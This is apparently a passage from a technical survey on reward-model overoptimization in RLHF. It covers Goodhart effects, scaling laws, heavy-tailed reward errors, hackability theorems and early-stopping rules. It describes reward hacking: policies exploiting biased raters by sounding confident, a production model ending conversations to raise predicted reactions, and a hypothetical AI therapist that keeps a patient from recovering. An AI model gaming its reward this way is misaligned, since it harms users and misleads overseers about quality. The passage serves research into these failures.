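If A has a quality of 1 and B a quality of 0, unbiased raters choose A about 73% of the time. If one judgement in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, the figure falls to 71%. A is still ahead, and more comparisons will make that clearer. But if raters give B a bonus of 2 for sounding confident, they choose A only 27% of the time, and more comparisons will make the reward model more likely to rank B above A. The comparisons depend only on the sum of quality and bias (q + b), so collecting more of them cannot separate the two.

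Biases in human labels that are small on ordinary answers could be large on the unusual answers that a strong optimizer finds, so Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased doesn't remove the problem. How large these biases are in practice is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky concluded that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters. For that to happen, the ratings must be biased and the policy must actually maximize them. In the same list, he argued that training on a precise objective does not by itself create a system that pursues that objective, which is a separate way for training to fail.

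### Christiano's defence of the research

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had always expected simple versions of learning from human ratings to run into difficulties, and that they might prove totally unworkable, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it had a chance to do harm. To address the first problem, he proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate actions. He thought most arguments that the approach had fatal problems applied only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knew how far beyond.

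Paul Christiano worked on RLHF because, before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. They had little interest in the deeper problems of a method they didn't expect to use. Once RLHF existed, researchers could observe its failures directly, and more complex proposals could reuse its parts. Christiano believed the work had fixed basic problems with language models and made research on harder ones easier. He also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment in general.

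Some people concerned about AI risk thought the research had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable. One critic argued that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had accelerated AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. His own "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Neither figure can be checked, because both depend on what would have happened without the research.

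### Which predictions were testable

Yudkowsky predicted that Hibbard's AI would work well until it became powerful. That is hard to test before such a system exists, because good behaviour from a weak system is consistent with both men's views. Hibbard's confidence in a superintelligent recognizer was also hard to test in advance. But researchers could test without a superintelligence whether a learner would draw the boundaries of ordinary concepts roughly where people do, and progress in machine learning has largely settled this narrower question in Hibbard's favour.

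The claims about approval are testable too. Experimenters can fit a reward model to judgements with a known bias, train a policy on it, and check whether the policy exploits the bias. They can also search for the inputs that a reward model scores highest and inspect them. To test whether a system will exploit less capable raters, they need only a task on which the system knows more than the rater and an independent way to check its answers. In 2018, Christiano asked for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Yudkowsky had given him the example of whether a group of agents who can each learn algebra in a day could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, but that was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

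## How true quality changes as a policy is optimized against a reward model

If a reward model overrates some answers, training a policy towards higher scores should improve its answers at first and then make them worse, as training finds more of the overrated ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can move from its starting point before its answers get worse, and many later measurements follow the same design.

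### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring changes in true quality with human judgements is expensive, because the differences are small and experimenters need a measurement at every stage of optimization. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model from the InstructGPT project with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), and defined its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the rest.

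Next they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

That pattern holds for averages over many prompts, but single prompts are much more erratic. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers ranked by a proxy with 12 million parameters. The top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48 on a scale where the starting policy averages 0. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

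### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. They used the square root because, for small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. The gain in average gold reward, R, followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

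The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to the measurements separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the constant that sets the KL penalty in RLHF. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how soon the improvement turns into a loss.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n. Rank all the answers the policy could give by proxy score, and let *u* be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that win gives

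$$\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. For n = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The formula then gives these gains:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
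| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt, but the first 16 answers provide 90% of the gain. Past the peak, the reward declines slowly because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers.

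Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the results accurately. They couldn't find an equally good formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly linearly with d, because a linear fit extrapolated poorly.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. If β is 0.4, the peak moves to d = 4.5, or about 20 nats. The formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted the data less well.

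Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also used more before the gold reward began to fall. A policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence but affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward, such as its choice between equally good phrasings. A limit in nats that is safe for one method therefore doesn't carry over to another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

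### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy is enough to make the gold reward lag behind the proxy reward. Some of the highest-scoring answers score that well because of lucky errors, so part of every increase in the score is illusory. But if the gold reward and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does. Other distributions can behave differently, as later theorems on proxy failure show. Gao and colleagues thought most of the decline in gold reward came from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

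*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human raters with language models, provides evidence that noisy labels matter too. Best-of-n sampling led to overoptimization when a random 25% of the labels were wrong, but not when 17.5% or none were. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward fell even though the labels contained no noise, but their proxies were much smaller than the gold model, which is another source of error.

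### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerated more optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and let only β fall with size. This made it possible to predict the peak gold reward from a proxy's size.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A model that guesses at random has a Bradley-Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693. In one test, one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

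Policy size made little difference. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion, so it had less to gain. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, even though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for policies that are.

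In these experiments, policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence than policies trained without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as ending training sooner, which developers can do instead if they know when to stop. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

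Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did for Pong. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k:

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Refitting over k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β are the same in every round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 160 million. The reward models became harder to exploit, especially when each new one trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. But for most of the methods tested, the gains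 shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. The quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy learns about quality only from M comparisons, and it can move at most K nats from a starting policy that has no information about quality. Its average gain Δ then has an upper limit:

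$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The term with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better on average than to pick the best of these. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which grows very slowly with m. The term with K follows from the same formula, because picking the best of m answers moves the policy by roughly log m nats, so a movement of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

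Once K is larger than about log(pM), moving the policy further can't raise this limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in line with log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can raise K by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large, that means drawing about ten times as many answers per prompt. The gain in quality is small, because going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million increases √(log M) only from 3.55 to 3.86.

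Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this form, with √M in place of M. For large datasets and budgets, the upper limit is therefore too high by a factor of at most about 1.4. Their proof uses an answer's expected gold reward, given all the comparisons, as its proxy score, so any policy that raises the average proxy reward raises the average gold reward by the same amount. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network fitted to comparisons. The theory limits the height of the peak, but the fall after it must come from errors that are absent from this ideal proxy.

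To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to M of these comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward. They then fitted curves to these peaks. For the smallest proxy, R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.992 with √(log M), 0.803 with √M and 0.571 with M. The larger proxies gave 0.989 and 0.972 with √(log M). The results were similar when they reweighted the answers by their scores, as the exact solution to the RLHF objective does. With random labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, R² stayed at about 0.95 for the smallest proxy.

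The evidence is therefore strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. Plain log M had an R² of 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) had a small but statistically significant advantage. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the datasets grew only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might get a different curve. Aouad and colleagues left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

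### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of KL penalty and measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

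As the penalty weakened and the policy moved further, this win rate rose and then fell. Policies with weak penalties often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which of these two formulas is better. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits another direct method when a different measure of training progress replaces d.

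Rafailov and colleagues attributed the decline to how little the training data constrains the policy. The DPO loss depends only on the policy's probabilities for answers in the dataset, so training can lower the loss by moving probability to answers that nobody has compared with others, some of which are bad.

Here the size of the policy did matter. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. This fits Gao and colleagues' results better than it might appear, because in DPO the policy's own probabilities determine the score, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

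### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The evidence is mixed on whether you can predict how much optimization a reward model will tolerate from how often it picks the better answer in comparisons it hasn't seen. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data were equally robust, whatever their size. But Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship, among models of the same size, between the accuracy of DPO's implicit score and the quality of the resulting policy.

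*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports cases in which training against the more accurate judge produced the worse policy. The judges were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters labelled the training data and rated the trained policies. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training against a verdict-only judge produced the policy with the highest peak rating. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

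Accuracy on human stories doesn't measure how well a judge will do on the policy's own stories, which change throughout training. Raychev and colleagues couldn't establish whether this explains the reversal, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, larger policies began to decline earlier. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130, the one with 4 billion at around step 320, and smaller ones at around step 460, near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence instead of equal training time, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with this one.

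*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) had reported the opposite result about reasoning. Gold scores showed the usual rise and fall for policies trained by judges that didn't reason, but reached very high levels for policies trained by reasoning judges. The choice of gold judge may explain the disagreement. The gold judge in the story-writing experiment gave verdicts without reasoning, and Raychev and colleagues acknowledged that it might share the preferences of the verdict-only judges it was grading.

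### Checks against human judgement

The gold standard in all these experiments is itself a model, and its judgments often differ from people's. The 32-billion-parameter model that judged stories agreed with Reddit readers' votes 79% of the time. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model agreed with human choices in 75.2% of held-out comparisons. Some of these disagreements are not errors, because people also disagree with each other.

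Shared biases are a more serious problem than low agreement. If the gold model has picked up raters' bias towards a confident tone, the proxy will learn it too. A policy that learns to sound confident then gains on both scores without getting better, and the measured peak comes later than the true one. Gao and colleagues called this mismatch between labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. The story-writing experiment contains a likely example. In one of the settings where the verdict-only judge did better, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger language model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

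Researchers keep using gold models because human evaluation is expensive and can't quickly provide a numerical score during training, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out. The existing human evidence is strongest for the rising part of the curve. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n sampling for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of only four answers significantly increased human preference, and the best-of-64 version did better than one trained by reinforcement learning.

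*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test of moderate and heavy optimization on users of a working chat product. Researchers trained policies partly on a reward model that predicted whether users would leave a "Love" reaction, and randomly assigned users to different versions. A moderate weight on this score increased the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight increased it by 28%. The reward model's predictions were therefore correct with real people, at least in direction. But the heavily optimized version had also started to end conversations unnecessarily. Love reactions couldn't serve as an independent measure of quality because the reward model had been trained to predict them, and the researchers had to read conversations manually to find the problem.

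The most direct comparison with human ratings comes from Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gave more weight to the texts with higher proxy scores, without training a policy or generating anything new. If r is the proxy score and J the human rating, a small amount of reweighting of strength t raises the average rating by about t·Cov(J, r). It costs about t²σ_r²/2 nats, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy score. Eliminating t gives the first term of their formula, and a more careful calculation gives the second:

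$$\text{gain} \;\approx\; A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad A = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}$$

This formula has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A and B in place of α and −β, but here it follows from the mathematics of small changes. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain in human ratings on the rest. For one set of news summaries, at 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.215 points and the average prediction error was 0.017. Using only the first term raised the error to 0.031, so the bend in the curve is measurable in human ratings even for very gentle optimization.

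Choi and colleagues tested the formula only up to 0.10 nats for their main results and 0.20 nats in a further check on two of the datasets. Best-of-2 sampling normally uses 0.19 nats, and the peak in the worked example above is at 4 nats. Their formula is an approximation for small changes, and they warned against using even a negative B to predict that human ratings will eventually fall.

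## When optimizing an imperfect score must go wrong

Optimization can raise quality and then lower it even when a policy has only three answers to choose from. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives each answer an acceptability q, the probability that it is good enough for the user, and a score s for a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. The reward model computes r = 0.6q + 0.4s.

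| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious score s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start, the reward looks trustworthy because A and B make up 98% of the policy's answers and the reward ranks them correctly. C is the worst answer but has the highest reward, and the policy rarely gives it.

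The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's rises by a factor of about four, while the ratio of C's to A's rises by only 22%. At β = 0.005, the ratio of C's to A's rises by a factor of 55.

| Penalty β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
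|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Weakening the penalty first moves probability from B to A, and acceptability peaks at about 0.86 near β = 0.035. By then B has almost no probability left, so further gains in reward have to come from moving probability from A to C. Below a β of about 0.008, the policy is worse than it was before training. The policy doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer for this to happen, since at β = 0.005 it still gives the best answer 31% of the time. The numbers would be the same if a programmer had written r by hand. Likewise, none of the theorems on proxy failure requires a hand-written score.

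### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because high scores are partly due to lucky errors, so true quality lags behind the score. Suppose a reward model's errors are independent of quality, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average. The winner of best-of-n sampling will therefore usually be worse than its score suggests, though it is still the answer most likely to be best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. But halving every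 score doesn't change which answer ranks first, so discounting improves the choice only when some scores are noisier than others.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Quality can change abruptly outside the familiar range, so this kind is harder to anticipate.

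*Causal* Goodhart can happen with answers of ordinary length. Gao and colleagues gave the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Length then predicts quality, but a policy can pad its answers without adding information.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The equivalent for a reward model is a policy that works out what the reward model responds to and deliberately manipulates it. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained were not capable of this.

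### Rare, very large errors

How bad regressional Goodhart gets depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores are associated with lower quality among the highest-scoring options.

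Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A policy could behave as before 99% of the time, and the rest of the time give answers with errors above 1,000. If p is the original probability of such answers and α the new one, the cost is

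$$\mathrm{KL} \;\approx\; \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{p} - \alpha$$

Here α is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, so the policy raises its average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, each of these changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats and raise the average by only 10.

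When the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, and no KL penalty, however strong, rules them out. If quality is light-tailed, their answers are on average hardly better than the starting policy's. This result shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that training may never find them, and that they can't exist if the reward is bounded.

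They also proved a more encouraging theorem. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The exact solution explains why. When the reward is quality V plus error X, the reweighting factor splits in two:

$$\exp\!\big((V+X)/\beta\big) = \exp(V/\beta)\,\exp(X/\beta)$$

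If X is independent of V, the second factor does not change the relative weight of good and bad answers. The policy favours quality exactly as it would with a perfect reward model, although the errors add some KL divergence. The theorem describes an ideal optimizer that reaches the exact solution.

Independence is a strong assumption, and being right on average is not enough without it. If a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones, the highest scores will go to middling answers with large positive errors.

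Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One, with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 chatbot answers. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. They couldn't search every sequence, so a heavy tail might still exist. But if the tails really are light, something else must have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality aren't independent. Answer C is an extreme case, because the feature that inflates its score comes with low acceptability.

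### Proxies that can never mislead

Ideally, a proxy would be simpler than the true reward but never score a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom can give a better plan and a worse one the same score, but it never ranks the worse plan higher.

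That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all policies equally. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one and lower the other. The result still holds when only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered.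 But for any finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

The strict result is the relevant one for language models because they sample their answers at random. It compares two policies and involves no maximizer, so its conclusion is weak, and training might never encounter the pair that the proxy misranks. For example, it hardly matters if a dishwashing robot's proxy undervalues solving climate change, because the robot won't do that by accident while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but they considered learned rewards almost certainly hackable. They recommended using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

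### Missing attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that omit some of what people value. In their main example, a platform's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

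Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16, and that none of them can fall below zero. Trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement raises utility until all four stand at 5 and utility reaches 20. The proxy keeps rising after that, until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being reach zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

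Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The harm depends on how low that minimum is and whether gains in other attributes can make up for it. Roughly, if utility eventually falls whenever an attribute goes to an extreme, then an omitted attribute that can fall far enough will bring utility below any given level. These results require an optimizer that eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

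A reward model takes the whole answer as input, but it is trained on raters' judgments, so its score may not reflect things the raters could not notice, such as whether a cited article exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep replacing the proxy as the state of the world changes, which in their model produces gains even in the worst case. Collecting new comparisons during training follows the same idea.

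### Rewarding the means to an end

People often approve of progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) showed that a reward model can go badly wrong if it learns to reward this progress as an end in itself.

The paper's example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a preparatory state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward, say 20. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each time step. From the preparatory state, it can either stay there or move to the goal, which leads back to waiting. The intended cycle takes 102 time steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per time step.

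If the proxy gives the preparatory step +1 instead of −1, the intended cycle earns 21 in proxy reward, about 0.21 per time step, while staying at the preparatory step forever earns 1 per time step. A policy that maximizes the proxy will therefore stay there and earn a true reward of −1 per time step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a small fixed share of a state's long-term value into its reward leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

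Standard reward learning can produce such a mixture. A person comparing two clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual formula models the preference using only the rewards earned within each clip. If people choose this way between single moves, the fitted reward equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant, even with unlimited data.

A similar failure had already occurred in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. A learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the trained policy stayed on the top rung. The theorems are about exact maximizers in the three-state example, but that policy came from ordinary training. The problem is likely to matter more for long tasks than for single answers, because the policy needs an intermediate stage where it can linger. Marklund and colleagues imagine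 an AI therapist that keeps persuading a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for one minute. It never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave.

### Stopping in time

Limited optimization can still bring real gains, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) works out when it is safe to keep optimizing. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function is then a direction in this space, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

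In a two-dimensional example, let the proxy be y and the true reward x + y, so that their directions are 45° apart. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves straight up to (0, 3), where both rewards are 3. There it meets a sloping boundary, along which it can rise by 1 only by moving 2 to the left. At (−2, 4) the proxy is 4 and the true reward is 2. The first stretch always raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90° apart and training starts away from the boundary. The true reward can fall once the boundary forces training to change direction.

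Someone who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can use this picture to decide when to stop. If R₁ is the proxy, J₁ a policy's expected proxy reward and η its position, training should end as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. In the example it is 1 on the way up and about 0.45 along the ceiling. The threshold is the sine of 45°, or 0.71, so the rule stops training at the ceiling. If the angle were known to be at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and training could safely continue. The rule applies to a sequence of intermediate policies and doesn't require training to reach the best possible score.

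Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Goodhart effects, in which the true reward rises and then falls, occurred in 19.3% of their experiments. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising.

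The exact geometry is impractical to compute for large systems, and the rule requires knowing θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or by checking the proxy against a more expensive measure such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails, and the policy may end up as bad as it would have been without early stopping.

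## Extreme outputs that reward models score highly

The theorems on proxy failure show when optimization lowers true quality, but mostly not what the resulting outputs look like. In the 2016 article *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky predicts that most utility functions people might write by hand or teach to an AI have their maximum at an edge of the solution space, where the solution looks to people like a weird extreme.

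### Edge instantiation and related ideas

Yudkowsky's argument uses Stuart Russell's observation that an optimizer maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. Suppose an AI maximizes the number of smiling faces it makes from an amount of matter M. If each face uses an amount m, the AI can make M/m faces, so it will make m as small as it can while each face still counts as a smile. The objective doesn't call for small faces, but maximizing it produces the molecular smiley faces from Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard.

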